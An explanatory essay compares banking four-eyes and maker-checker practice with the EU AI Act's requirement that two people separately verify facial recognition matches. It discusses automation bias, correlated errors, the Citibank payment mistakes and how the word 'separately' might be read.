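# Two-person verification rules for AI decisions, from banking four-eyes practice to the EU AI Act

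## What a two-person rule is meant to do

A two-person rule forbids an action until at least two people have approved it. Banks call it the four-eyes principle, and they pioneered it, according to *Banking and Bookkeeping*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook. Armed forces apply it to nuclear weapons. The European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, now includes such a rule for certain systems that recognise people from their faces or other bodily features.

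Britain is outside the EU, but its ports offer an example of a two-person rule in use. Immigration officers there use live facial recognition, software that compares each face passing a camera with a watchlist of photographs. The watchlist covers people under a deportation order, people whom prosecutors seek for immigration crimes, and people wanted on a court warrant for such crimes. Under the Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026), a police officer runs the equipment and reviews the image when the software raises an alert. If that officer thinks it is a match, an immigration officer reviews it too. A description goes to another immigration officer only if both reviewers agree. That officer then approaches the passenger and establishes who they are.

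The port system performs remote biometric identification, which means using AI to name people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data (here, measurements of the face) with a reference database. It outputs a proposed match, which is a claim that the person seen is a particular person in the database. The two officers who review the image are verifiers, who must check a proposed match and confirm or reject it.

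A proposed match, or alert, means only that two pictures resemble each other by more than a chosen amount, and strangers sometimes resemble each other. According to the definitions in Cumbria Constabulary's *Live Facial Recognition (LFR) Vans Procedures* (2026), the software turns each face into a digital template, scores its similarity to those on the watchlist, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold that its users have chosen. (The Home Office requires a threshold above 0.64.) A higher threshold flags fewer innocent passers-by but misses more wanted people. In the first week of a police trial in Western Australia, the software scanned more than 130,000 faces and raised 33 alerts, two of which were wrong, according to *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*, a report in the trade publication Biometric Update.

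Verifiers can make two kinds of error. In a wrongful rejection, a verifier turns down a correct match, and a wanted person is not stopped. In a wrongful confirmation, a verifier accepts a false match, and the harm depends on what the authorities do next. At the port, an officer questions the passenger. In Florida, Jacksonville sheriff's officers relied on a false match when they arrested Jalil Richardson of North Carolina over a stolen car. He lost his job and custody of his children, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. Richardson complained that the officer in charge of the results "just automatically put a warrant out for my arrest."

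### Stopping dishonesty and catching mistakes

People adopt two-person rules for two quite different purposes, and it is easy to slide from one to the other without noticing.

A two-person rule is sometimes meant to stop a dishonest person. A bank clerk who can make payments alone can pay himself. If every payment needs a colleague's approval, he has to recruit the colleague or deceive her. Recruiting her means revealing his plan to someone who may refuse, report him or demand a share of the money. Security engineers call this way of splitting responsibility dual control. An earlier edition of *Banking and Bookkeeping* says that, where staff work under it, most frauds need two or more of them to collude.

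At other times, the rule is meant to catch honest mistakes. Suppose the same clerk accidentally types an extra zero. He isn't attempting fraud, so the need for an accomplice doesn't stop him. The payment goes out unless his colleague reads the figure and notices the error, so requiring her approval doesn't help if she gives it without checking.

A two-person rule can work well against dishonesty and badly against mistakes because a thief plans ahead and can be deterred. Even if his colleague usually approves payments without reading them, he cannot be sure that she will not read this one, and the risk may be enough to put him off. So a fairly lazy approver still deters a good deal of theft. She cannot deter accidental errors, and she catches them only when she happens to look.

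An approver who is known never to read what she signs is no obstacle to a thief, who can use her signature without her knowing what she has approved. The rule also fails against anyone who can bypass the procedure. *Banking and Bookkeeping* warns that a person with deep enough access to the computers may alter the underlying records. Still, the rule requires much less attention from the approver to prevent theft than to catch errors.

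The nuclear two-person rule shows that a second person can be a useful safeguard while exercising little judgement. In American missile silos, a launch takes two keys, placed too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed, according to President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) required at least two authorised people to be present during any operation in a "no-lone zone". Units had to report a violation when a lone individual there had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if he had touched nothing. The rule was mainly meant to guard against the lone individual, but it also addressed mistakes by requiring that each member of the pair be able to detect an incorrect act promptly.

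Two-person rules for face recognition exist mainly to catch mistakes. EU lawmakers justified theirs in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede a European law, by saying that an "incorrect match" can have significant consequences for the person concerned (the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the text). The rules also guard against dishonesty, since an officer who wanted to stop a particular passenger and blame the camera would need a second officer to go along. But the usual danger at the port is that the software proposes the wrong person and two honest people confirm the match.

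What the second person checks also matters. The Jacksonville report describes a case in which a sex offender sent an undercover officer two photographs he had copied from another man's Facebook page. Police ran the photographs through a face database, got a name and arrested the man in the pictures, a supermarket assistant manager who had no part in the crime. The software had apparently found the right face, so two verifiers comparing the images would have correctly confirmed the match, and the wrong man would still have gone to jail. The missing check was whether the man in the photographs was the man who had sent them.

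### Who does the work and who checks it

Much of the confusion about "having two people on it" comes from running together three arrangements.

- **Two people do the work.** Two officers turn two keys, or two cashiers count the same notes. Each knows at first hand what happened, because each did it.
- **One person does the work and another checks it.** A clerk prepares a payment and a supervisor approves it. The supervisor sees less than the clerk did, but she can ask him what the payment is for, and he knows that she may.
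- **Two people check what a third party produced.** This is the situation at the port. Neither verifier made the proposed match, and neither has first-hand knowledge of how it came about.

When that third party is a machine, the verifiers get a similarity score with no argument to test. A human colleague who proposes a match can give reasons ("it's the ear, look at the ear") and can feel foolish when the reasons turn out to be bad. A machine also cannot be deterred, so the mechanism that works against thieves does not work on it.

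The software's mistakes are also hard for a second person to catch. People who propose matches get tired, misread a name or pick up the wrong file, and a colleague may spot an error like that at once. Face recognition software raises an alert only when two images score as similar, so the people it flags wrongly are the ones most likely to look like somebody on the list, along with some whom bad light or a turned head has made hard to judge. Both officers then compare the same difficult pair of pictures, and a likeness that misleads the police officer may well mislead the immigration officer. These are correlated errors, which two verifiers tend to make on the same cases, so the second verifier adds less than an independent check would.

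Both verifiers also start from the same proposal. At the port, the software has already matched the woman in the grey coat to someone on the watchlist, and each officer has only to agree. Neither is asked to search the watchlist for her face.

Adding more people does not cure excessive trust in a computer system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches. A criminal prosecution involves many people, yet those who relied on the system preferred to believe that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft, despite substantial evidence that the computer was wrong. The system did not use AI, which if anything makes the example more worrying.

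### Trusting the machine and trusting each other

Even an honest, competent verifier may not check a decision properly. Psychologists have named the two main reasons to expect this.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking the evidence. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong direction from the machine, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. A driver who follows the satnav into a closed road despite the sign makes an error of commission. As an example of omission, Kahn and colleagues quote Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who tried the company's driver-assistance system in 2016 and wrote that he became so comfortable with it that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls.

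At the port, an error of commission occurs when the software wrongly identifies someone as a wanted man and the verifier agrees. An error of omission occurs when a person on the watchlist walks by, the software raises no alert and no officer checks the face. The two-person rule can prevent only the first kind of error, because verifiers receive a case only after an alert.

Telling people to be careful may not be enough to overcome automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed the empirical studies available at the time and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. The review found the bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals, which weakens the hope that a second verifier will solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues are more optimistic, calling the problem tractable and proposing standards for what users must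 understand about a system before they rely on it. The two positions are compatible if training reduces the bias without removing it, but a port manager who considers the problem solved once the officers are trained is probably wrong.

A machine's record can encourage verifiers to confirm its alerts without checking them. If the two wrong alerts in Western Australia were among the 33, a verifier who confirmed every alert would have been right 31 times. Few people keep checking carefully when the machine is right that often. The Home Office tolerates up to one false alert for every 1,000 people who pass the camera. At that rate, the Australian crowd would have produced about 130 false alerts, and with the same 31 true ones, roughly four in five alerts would have been wrong. Verifiers might then get into the habit of rejecting alerts, and the main risk would be that they reject correct ones.

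Having a colleague can lead to social loafing, which means putting less effort into a shared task than one would put in alone. Someone helping to carry a sofa may lift less without deciding to, because the sofa is moving and there seems to be no need to lift harder. Verifiers can also put less effort into checking a proposed match. Both officers at the port have a reason to, because the police officer knows that someone else will look before anyone stops the passenger, and the immigration officer knows that someone else already has.

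The second of those thoughts depends on how the port organises the work. The immigration officer's check is sequential, meaning that it begins after the first verifier has finished. In a parallel check, both verifiers examine the same case over the same period. Either sort of check may be blind, meaning that each verifier works without knowing the other's answer. The port's check cannot be blind for the immigration officer, even if the police officer says nothing, because the immigration officer receives only cases that the police officer has accepted.

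A second verifier gives the first a reason to look harder and a reason to look less, and the wording of a two-person rule does not determine which is stronger. If the police officer relies on the software and the immigration officer relies on the police officer, the passenger gets two approvals and hardly any scrutiny. That could be worse than having one verifier who knows that nobody will check after her. But the police officer also knows that a colleague from another service will see whether he has approved a bad match, and people often take more trouble over work that someone else will inspect. The immigration officer may also check carefully because he enjoys finding mistakes.

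When a machine makes the proposal, the value of a two-person rule depends on whether the two verifiers check more carefully because there are two of them or rely on each other.

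## How banks apply the four-eyes principle

Bankers use "four eyes" for two separate rules. The first requires at least two people to direct a bank. The second requires another person to approve a payment or loan before it goes ahead. A bank can follow either rule without following the other. The second rule resembles the check at the port, but the European banking directives specify a number of people only for the first.

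### Two people to run the bank

The rule on directors entered European law with the Council of the European Communities' *First Council Directive* (1977), which set minimum conditions for licensing credit institutions (businesses that take deposits and make loans). National authorities could license one only if "at least two persons" effectively directed it, and both needed a good reputation and enough experience. The preamble lists protecting savings and fair competition as general aims but does not explain why two people were required.

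Member states could exempt existing local banks from the rule if they belonged permanently to a central body. The central body and its members had to be jointly liable for each other's debts, or the central body had to guarantee them. Somebody also had to monitor the finances of the whole group, and the central body's management had to have the power to give the local banks orders. A local bank with one director was apparently acceptable if somebody above that director could overrule him.

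Britain, then a member state, put the same test into its *Banking Act 1979*. The EU repeated it in 2000 among the requirements for starting and running a credit institution, in Article 6 of Directive 2000/12/EC. It is now in Article 13(1) of Directive 2013/36/EU, and its wording barely changed over 36 years.

The word "effectively" matters because a second director in name only would not meet the requirement. But the article does not require both directors to approve any particular decision, such as a payment. One may run lending and the other everything else, each deciding alone. The rule ensures that a bank does not depend on one person, who might fall ill or steal.

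### A payment, from maker to checker

Suppose a client asks its bank to pay a supplier €48,000 on Friday. An employee called the maker types in the payee, the account number, the amount and the date. The system holds the payment. A second employee, the checker, compares the entry with the client's instruction and either releases the payment or sends it back. The software can require a second person by stopping the maker's login from releasing the maker's own entry, but it cannot ensure that the checker reads the entry before releasing it.

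Some banks add a third person. *Multimillion-Dollar Mistake*, an account of the Revlon case below by the law firm Armstrong Teasdale, describes what Citibank called its "six-eye" procedure, in which a maker entered the payment, a checker reviewed and verified it, and an approver did a final review.

A checker's usefulness depends on what she compares the entry with. She can catch a wrong digit if she has the client's instruction beside her. If she sees just the screen, she can catch only entries that look odd, and €84,000 looks no odder than €48,000. Even with the instruction, she will release a fraudulent payment if the instruction was forged, because the entry will match it. The log will show the same two names in all three cases, although the checks were different.

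### A German loan, from sales to back office

Approving a loan takes more judgement than checking a payment, which is mostly a matter of accuracy. Germany has an unusually detailed two-person rule for loans in the *Mindestanforderungen an das Risikomanagement* (2026), or "minimum requirements for risk management", usually shortened to MaRisk. In this circular, the German financial supervisor, BaFin, explains what the Banking Act's duty to manage risk means in practice. Section BTO 1.1 covers votes on loans.

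BTO 1.1 separates a bank's sales side (*Markt*), which deals with customers and brings in loans, from its back office (*Marktfolge*), which is independent of sales. The separation applies up to director level, so one director cannot be in charge of both. Depending on the kind, size, complexity and risk of the loan, a decision to lend needs two approving votes, one from each part.

If a bakery chain wants to borrow €2 million for a new production hall, its adviser on the sales side gathers the accounts, writes up the case and votes to approve the loan. The file then goes to an analyst in the back office. She doesn't have to repeat the adviser's work, but BaFin asks for at least a "material plausibility check". She considers whether the reasoning makes sense to her, how much weight the adviser's vote deserves, and whether the amount and form of the loan are defensible. She must have access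 to all the important documents. The bank may record both votes in a single document.

If she votes no, the bank must either refuse the loan or pass it to somebody with more authority. If a committee decides, the bank must set the majorities so that sales cannot outvote the back office. If both approve, somebody checks before the money is paid out that the people who decided had the authority to do so, and that the bakery has met the conditions in its contract. MaRisk uses the term *Vier-Augen-Prinzip* (four-eyes principle) for this later check, as one usual way of carrying it out.

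The back office's vote is a sequential check and it isn't blind, so MaRisk relies on a difference of interest. The adviser wants the customer, and the analyst gains nothing from the sale. The circular protects that difference at several points:

- The sales side may not review the collateral that the bank treats as important for risk.
- A person with a private relationship to the borrower should not sway the decision.
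- When the bank lends to its own employees there is no sales side, so a suitable department that does not process the loan, such as personnel, takes part instead.
- If a director uses a personal power to approve loans and goes against the votes, the bank must highlight the decision in its risk report. The same applies when the director in charge of the back office uses that power.

Having an analyst review an adviser's proposal protects against bad motives better than against errors. An analyst who reads carefully will catch a proposal that presents the customer too favourably. She will have more trouble catching an honest mistake in a tidy file, because nobody asks her to recalculate the figures from the source.

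### When one vote is enough

MaRisk often lets a bank dispense with the second vote, probably most commonly for ordinary small loans. Each bank sets its own threshold for which lending matters to its risk, and loans below it need only one vote. BaFin expects standardised mass lending to fall below the threshold. Even when a customer's total debt is above it, the bank may simplify the procedure for a relatively small extra loan.

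One internal vote may also be enough when a third party has brought the loan. A state development bank often receives applications through the customer's regular bank, which has already reviewed them. If the loan matters for the development bank's risk, its one vote must in principle come from someone independent of sales. Relying on the earlier review is reasonable to a point, but the regular bank may be less careful if it passes on much of the risk, and the circular does not require anyone to check that review as a condition for using a single vote. The bank may also drop the second vote on a loan brought by a third party when outside rules, such as the law on subsidised housing, leave little room for discretion.

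Only one vote is needed for a loan to rescue a struggling borrower or a loan in a portfolio the bank is running down. That vote comes from the side independent of sales, because the sales-side voter may have recommended the original loan.

Finally, very small banks may do without the two departments' votes if the directors themselves process and decide the loans that matter for risk. The exemption relies on directors knowing what they are signing because they handled the file personally, which is quite likely in a bank of thirty people.

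### What the 2026 revision changed

BaFin consulted on a ninth amendment to MaRisk in April and May 2026 and issued the final text on 30 June. It took effect that day, but banks have until 1 January 2027 to comply with any new duties.

*Die 10. MaRisk* (2026), a briefing by the Bundesbank and BaFin, notes that MaRisk no longer covers significant banks, the large ones that the European Central Bank supervises directly. BaFin therefore now requires two votes on the bakery's loan only if the bakery's bank is not a significant one.

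The exemption for the smallest banks became much wider. Before, a bank could drop the separation only if it had at most €100 million in loans, exactly two directors and a simple lending business. Now it qualifies as very small if its balance sheet has averaged no more than €1 billion over four years. The old limit measured loans and the new one measures the balance sheet, so they aren't directly comparable, but the new one almost certainly covers many more banks. The directors must still handle the important loans themselves, and dropping the separation must be proportionate to the size and complexity of the lending.

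A less conspicuous change concerns the back office's signature. Alongside the final text, BaFin (2026) published a comparison of the old and new wording. Under an explanatory note in the old version, when one document recorded both votes, the back office approved by signing or by releasing the file electronically, and it was not to do so *aus Gefälligkeit*, as a favour. The new text omits that sentence, as well as a remark that more complex loans call for a more intensive plausibility check.

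BaFin says in its covering letter that it removed many explanations to make the circular shorter and more principles-based, and that it has not lowered the standard in general. A bank would therefore be unwise to read the deletion as permission to cast a second vote as a favour, which is still not a plausibility check. But the deleted sentence was the only one in that passage to name this problem, and an analyst could have cited it to resist a pushy colleague.

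The revised text tightens one requirement, for risk-relevant loans that come through a third party. The bank's own vote on these loans "must" now, "in principle", be independent of sales, where the old text had "should". The revised text also keeps the duty to describe any use of automated models in credit decisions, but it doesn't settle whether a model's output could count as a vote.

### Three approvals and one false belief: Citibank and Revlon

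In August 2020 Citibank was collecting loan payments from the cosmetics company Revlon and passing them to the lenders. Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) puts the loans at $1.8 billion, most of them not due for another three years. Revlon was restructuring its debt, and the bank had to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. Along with the interest, it sent them nearly $900 million of principal out of its own money.

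The cause was the bank's loan software, Flexcube. To pay the interest in this kind of restructuring, staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the loan in full, then divert the principal to an internal "wash account" to keep it in the bank. Cadwalader's *When Six Eyes Just Aren't Enough* explains that the software sent any payment out as an external wire unless somebody overrode the default.

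To override the default for the principal, the maker had to fill in three boxes on the screen, labelled principal, front and fund, but filled in only the first. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York found in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021) that the maker, the checker and the approver all believed the first box was enough. The bank's manual gave the correct instruction. The approver's email to the checker reflected the mistaken belief: "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

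As far as the findings show, all three people considered the point on which the payment went wrong, and all three made the same mistake, which makes this an almost pure example of correlated errors. The checker and the approver each looked for the principal box, found it filled in, and were satisfied. A fourth person with the same training would very probably have approved the payment too.

The software warned that funds would leave the bank and asked whether to continue. The staff expected this, since they were paying interest, and the warning did not state the amount. A figure of $900 million where everyone expected about $8 million would have exposed the mistake even to someone who knew nothing about the boxes. Citibank's three people all checked whether the settings were right, when one of them could have checked the total about to go out instead.

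The bank discovered the error the next day and asked for its money back. Some lenders returned it, but ten investment firms, which had received more than $500 million in total, refused. Each lender had received exactly what Revlon owed it, which helped the firms argue that the payment had looked deliberate. They relied on a rule that a creditor may keep money sent by mistake if the money pays a genuine debt and the creditor had no notice of the mistake. In February 2021 Judge Jesse Furman ruled for the firms.

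In September 2022 the federal appeals court in New York overturned the ruling. It held that the warning signs should have led the lenders to ask about the payment, and that the old rule did not protect them because the debt was not yet due. Two years after the payment, Citibank was therefore entitled to get the money back.

Banking Dive, a trade publication, quotes Furman's view that, although the six-eye procedure "obviously failed" here, the unprecedented nature of the mistake suggested that it had "generally been successful". Nobody had lost money on this scale in this way before, but that could be because checkers catch such errors, because makers seldom commit them, or because somebody notices afterwards and recovers the money quietly. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to know how many wrong entries the makers produced and how many the checkers stopped, and a count of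 disasters reveals neither number.

### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024, Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, according to the February 2025 Financial Times article *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in "near miss"*. One employee entered the payment and a second checked it before the bank processed it, but neither caught the error. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's balances about 90 minutes after the credit was posted, and the bank reversed the credit some hours later. No money left the bank.

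According to the report, the payment had become stuck in the normal system, so staff turned to a rarely used backup screen. Its amount field was prefilled with fifteen zeros, which the person entering the payment had to delete. As at Citibank in 2020, an unfamiliar screen had a default that did something its users did not expect. But only someone who knew what the boxes meant could have spotted the Revlon error, whereas $81 trillion is several times the annual output of the United States. It is hard to see how anyone who read that amount could have approved it. Perhaps the checker looked at the account and the payee but not the amount, though this is not clear from the report.

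Citigroup said its controls had found the error promptly and that others would have stopped the money from leaving. That seems to be true. A person watching the balances afterwards, using different information from the maker and the checker, caught the error that the second approval had missed.

According to an internal report cited in the same article, the bank had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and thirteen in 2023, meaning payments of the wrong amount that it managed to recover. These are few compared with the number of payments a global bank makes, but each had presumably passed whatever approvals it needed. They also suggest that "unprecedented" describes the loss better than the mistake.

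### Does a second approval make better loans?

To measure how much a second approval helps, researchers can compare similar loans with and without one. Case histories can't show this because nobody writes up the loans that a second approver stopped. Tobias Berg's *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (2015) makes this comparison using about 75,000 mortgage applications to a large European bank between 2008 and 2011.

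The bank required a risk manager's approval only for applications that looked risky on hard information, meaning facts such as income and debts that go into a score. It used a sharp cutoff, which it moved during the period. Applicants just on either side of the cutoff were almost alike, but those on the risky side needed a second person's approval. Berg compared these two groups, and also compared applicants who fell on different sides of the cutoff before and after it moved. Involving the risk manager cut the default rate by more than half.

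That is a large effect from a well-designed study, and it is the best evidence in banking that a second approval can reduce defaults. But the study covers only one bank's mortgages from around the time of the financial crisis, when there may have been more bad loans to catch. The lower default rate also has a drawback if the risk manager turned away some people who would have repaid.

In Berg's study, the second person was a risk manager whose job was to question loans, while the loan officer's job was to make them. His result supports MaRisk's choice of a back office with no stake in the sale, but it does not show that a second loan officer, paid and trained like the first, would have cut defaults by half or at all.

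Loan officers can also learn what the second person looks for. Martin Brown, Matthias Schaller, Simone Westerfeld and a colleague studied this in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (2015), using credit ratings of small businesses. Under internal control, a credit officer had to approve the rating a loan officer proposed. Loan officers who faced this control proposed inflated ratings, and credit officers, expecting this, reversed part of the inflation. More experienced loan officers inflated the parts of the rating that credit officers were least likely to correct.

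Here the two people bargained, rather than looking harder or relying on each other. Each knew what the other was doing, and some of their effort went into adding padding to the rating and then removing it. The second approval did remove some of the padding, but a bank that measured its value by how often credit officers corrected a rating would have counted errors that the control itself had encouraged. The study also suggests that a fixed checking routine becomes less effective as people learn it. A police officer who knows what the immigration officer usually rejects might bargain in the same way, though software that proposes a face match does not.

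*The Incentive Effect of Scores* (2013), by Daniel Paravisini and Antoinette Schoar, describes a trial on credit committees, groups who decide loans together, at a Colombian bank that lends to small businesses. The researchers randomised whether and when a committee received the bank's new computer-generated credit score. Scores made the committees more productive and the lending more profitable, and managers had to step in less.

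Committees that had to reach a first view before they saw the score also put in more effort and decided more cases, although all they had learned was that a score was coming. The likely reason is that a committee that has approved a case without proper scrutiny, or put off deciding it, looks careless if the score then points to a different decision. So people seem to work harder when something will soon show whether they have done the work. However, Paravisini and Schoar did not compare committees with single officers, so their trial is not evidence that several people decide better than one.

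### Do two officials take fewer bribes?

The four-eyes principle is supposed to keep people honest because a wrongdoer would need an accomplice. Jan Schikora tested a similar idea in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (2011), using a standard corruption game. One participant played a person seeking a favour and could offer money to another, who played an official. The official could accept the money and grant the favour, which harmed other participants. In the four-eyes version, two officials had to decide together.

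Schikora found that corruption went up when officials decided in pairs, and traced the increase to how the pairs reached their decisions. Unlike a lone official, who has only their own conscience to consult, two people discussing a decision can give each other reasons to act corruptly, and "we would both be better off" is an easy one to offer.

The experiment does not refute the banks' practice, because it left out much of the risk of having an accomplice. Participants could not lose a career or a pension, or be prosecuted. The two officials in the game also had the same interest in the bribe and decided jointly, whereas MaRisk gives the second vote to someone from a department with different aims, who receives the file after the first person has taken a position.

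Schikora's result does count against the looser belief that adding any second person makes a decision less corrupt. Two officers from the same unit who share targets and usually settle things between themselves are more like his pairs than like Berg's loan officer and risk manager.

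## What the EU AI Act requires, and of whom

The officials in Schikora's experiment shared an interest in the bribe and made their decision together. The EU AI Act requires two people to check a face match "separately" before anyone acts on it, but they may have the same employer, the same manager and the same reasons to want a match.

Under Article 14(5), the deployer, meaning the body that uses the system, may take "no action or decision" on the basis of an identification until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Both need "the necessary competence, training and authority". The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives this text as it stood on 27 July 2026. A further paragraph allows EU or national law to lift the requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work. The rule applies from 2 December 2027, though some systems already in use by then may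 never come under it.

The Commission prints a summary above the article and warns that the summary isn't legally binding. The summary leaves out the word "separately" and mentions only "critical decisions", although the article covers any action or decision.

### Which systems the rule covers

Article 14(5) applies only to remote biometric identification systems, which are listed in point 1(a) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. These systems identify people without their active involvement. The definition in Recital 17 covers any technology and any type of biometric data, so voice recognition can count as well as face recognition. It excludes biometric verification, which artificialintelligenceact.eu describes as a one-to-one comparison that confirms a claimed identity.

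The European Commission gives examples on both sides of the line, and most of the uses below come from its list.

| Use | Does the two-person rule apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Police try to name a burglar from a security camera's footage | Yes | The burglar takes no part, and the software searches a database |
| Someone searches stadium footage after an incident to identify offenders | Yes | The spectators take no part |
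| A broadcaster searches its archive for a public figure's face or voice | Yes | The rule is not limited to policing |
| Fans step up to a camera at a stadium gate, which looks for people on a banned list | No | The fans take an active part |
| A phone unlocks when it recognises its owner | No | The owner takes part, and the phone confirms one identity |
| A bank compares a new customer's selfie with their passport | No | The customer takes part, and the bank confirms one identity |
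| Police software groups the faces in footage from one crime scene | No | It uses no outside database and names nobody |
| Police follow a suspect from camera to camera by clothing and body outline | No | It uses no biometric data |

The European Commission lists face checks at a stadium gate under "Examples out of scope". If a football club checks faces at the turnstile against a list of banned fans, one steward may turn a fan away based on a match. If the club uses the same software to scan the crowd on the concourse, two people must confirm the match first, although a false match can send an innocent fan home in either case.

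The distinction is reasonable to the extent that a fan at the turnstile knows the camera is there and can object immediately, while someone police identify from old footage may first hear of it when officers knock on the door. This defence weakens as the camera becomes less noticeable. The Commission also excludes a "smart corridor" that photographs people as they walk through and compares them with a database of registered visitors, because those who registered are taking part. People who haven't registered have not agreed to take part, and staff or automatic doors may remove them. However, a false match in this system lets a stranger in, so having a second person confirm matches would do little for anyone the system wrongly keeps out.

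A non-binding guide to human oversight from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), offers a different test that could mislead. It says the Act refers to identification, which looks for a match in an entire population, as distinct from "recognition", which looks within a limited group chosen beforehand. On that test, the watchlist at the British port might seem to fall outside the rule because it is a limited group. But the Act's definition sets no minimum size for the database. It depends on whether the person takes an active part, and the passengers at the port do not.

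That test emerged from an argument over the word "remote". Slovenia found the word confusing and removed it from the draft while chairing the Council, the body of national governments. *New compromise on AI Act redefines biometric recognition conditions*, published by Biometric Update, reports that member states then realised fingerprints would come under the Act without it. A compromise draft in 2022 restored the word for systems that worked from a distance and without the person's active involvement. The final text describes distance only as typical, so whether a system counts as remote depends mainly on whether the person is actively involved.

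Some users are exempt regardless of what their system does. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity, so Article 14(5) does not bind a householder who runs a burglar's picture through an app, but it does bind a security firm that does this for him. Article 2, as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, also excludes systems whose output is used only for national security.

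Annex III covers these uses only where other law permits them, and the Act itself bans most live use by police. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists four conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply: the system performs remote biometric identification, it works in real time, the space is publicly accessible, and the purpose is law enforcement. The European Parliament had wanted a full ban on real-time biometric surveillance but gave up that position in the December 2023 deal, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*. The exceptions listed by Mishcon de Reya include searching for abduction victims and missing people, preventing a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in certain crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A police force that uses live biometric identification under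 one of these exceptions still needs two verifiers, unless the separate exemption in Article 14(5) also applies.

### What has to wait for the second person

"Action" is a broad term. If the software on the concourse flags a man as a banned fan, a steward who walks over and asks his name has acted on the identification. A steward who radios his description to the exits probably has too. One person alone can safely do little more than look at the pictures again and fetch a colleague.

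Two-person verification can be awkward because a man walking through a crowd may be gone in a minute. Recital 73, the explanatory paragraph behind the rule, states that the requirement "should not pose unnecessary burden or delays" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 73*). But a recital guides how courts and authorities read an article and doesn't bind on its own, so a deployer cannot skip the second verifier to avoid a delay. The safer conclusion is that a live system needs two verifiers on duty whenever it is running.

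Article 14(5) requires two people to confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, but one person can reject a match without review. The rule is meant to prevent harm from incorrect matches, so it does not protect against wrongful rejections. These may be worse than wrongful confirmations when the deployer is searching for a missing child. Deployers can choose to have a second person review rejected matches.

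The article also does not cover disagreement between the two verifiers. It requires confirmation by "at least two" people, so a deployer whose second verifier refuses could keep asking others until one agrees, which would comply with the wording but defeat its purpose. When the back office of a German bank votes against a loan, the bank must refuse the loan or refer it to someone with more authority. A deployer of face recognition would do well to decide in advance what a refusal means and who, if anyone, may overrule it.

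Finally, the two people need only verify the identification, and not that the person did anything wrong.

### Does "separately" mean blind?

Article 14(5) does not use the word "blind", and "separately" has at least three plausible meanings.

On the narrowest reading, each verifier must carry out their own check. If two guards look at one screen and one nods when the other says "that's him, isn't it?", they have made only one check. On a stricter reading, the verifiers must also not discuss the case until both have decided. On the strictest, neither may know what the other has decided, even if they have not discussed the case.

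The wording best supports the narrowest reading, that two people must each verify the result but may know each other's answers. The exemption in Article 14(5) refers to "a separate verification by at least two natural persons", and Recital 73 to "the separate verifications by the different persons". Both phrases describe separate acts, without addressing what one verifier may know about the other's. If lawmakers had wanted a blind check, they could easily have required the second person to decide without knowing the first person's answer.

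Recital 73 supports the same reading. It allows one of the two verifiers to be "the person operating or using the system". That person will often be the one who asks a colleague for a second opinion, and asking reveals that the match looks plausible. Recital 73 also suggests that automatic log entries could be enough as a record of the verifications. The Act does not require the log to show whether one verifier had seen the other's answer, which would be a strange omission if the rule depended on it.

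The argument for a blind check rests on the purpose of the rule, which is to stop incorrect matches from hurting people. Lawmakers also knew that people rely too much on machines, since Article 14(4) requires the provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. A verifier who has just seen a colleague press "confirm" may rely on the colleague in the same way. If so, a second check made with the first answer visible is separate only in form. A court that interprets laws according to their purpose could accept this argument. But it depends heavily on the word "separately", and a lawyer advising a deployer would probably conclude that the Act requires two distinct checks but does not require them to be blind.

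Published guidance has not settled whether the two people may see each other's answers. The passages on biometric systems in AESIA's guide call for a procedure that ensures "separate verification of two separate persons" but do not address this question. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, summarises the rule as verification by two natural persons, without "separately", and says that views on the meaning of oversight will affect how organisations approach it.

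A deployer can satisfy every reading of the requirement by having both verifiers examine the match at the same time, on their own screens, with neither seeing the other's answer until both have answered. The British port's procedure, if an EU country adopted it, would satisfy only the weaker readings, because the immigration officer sees only matches that the police officer has already accepted. Experiments can test whether hiding the first answer makes verifiers more accurate, but the legal question does not depend on the result.

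### Who the two people may be

A "natural person" in law is a human being, as opposed to a company. Recital 73 allows the two people to come "from one or more entities", so a shopping centre could use two of its own guards, or one of its own and one from a contractor. Since the operator may be one of the two, a deployer that already has somebody watching the alerts needs only one more person.

Under the recital, a remote service could supply second verifiers to many deployers at once. These verifiers would have no stake in catching a particular suspect, much as a back-office analyst at a German bank gains nothing from a sale. But a worker who confirms matches all day for forty clients, perhaps with a target for speed, may have little reason to check each one carefully. The deployer would still have to make sure that this worker met the same standard as its own staff.

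The Act requires verifiers to have competence, training and authority, but it sets no test for any of them. Authority is the easiest to interpret. Under Article 14(4), the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard or override its output, so a verifier must be free to reject it. A trainee who would get into trouble for contradicting the head of security arguably lacks authority, even with a login and a training certificate.

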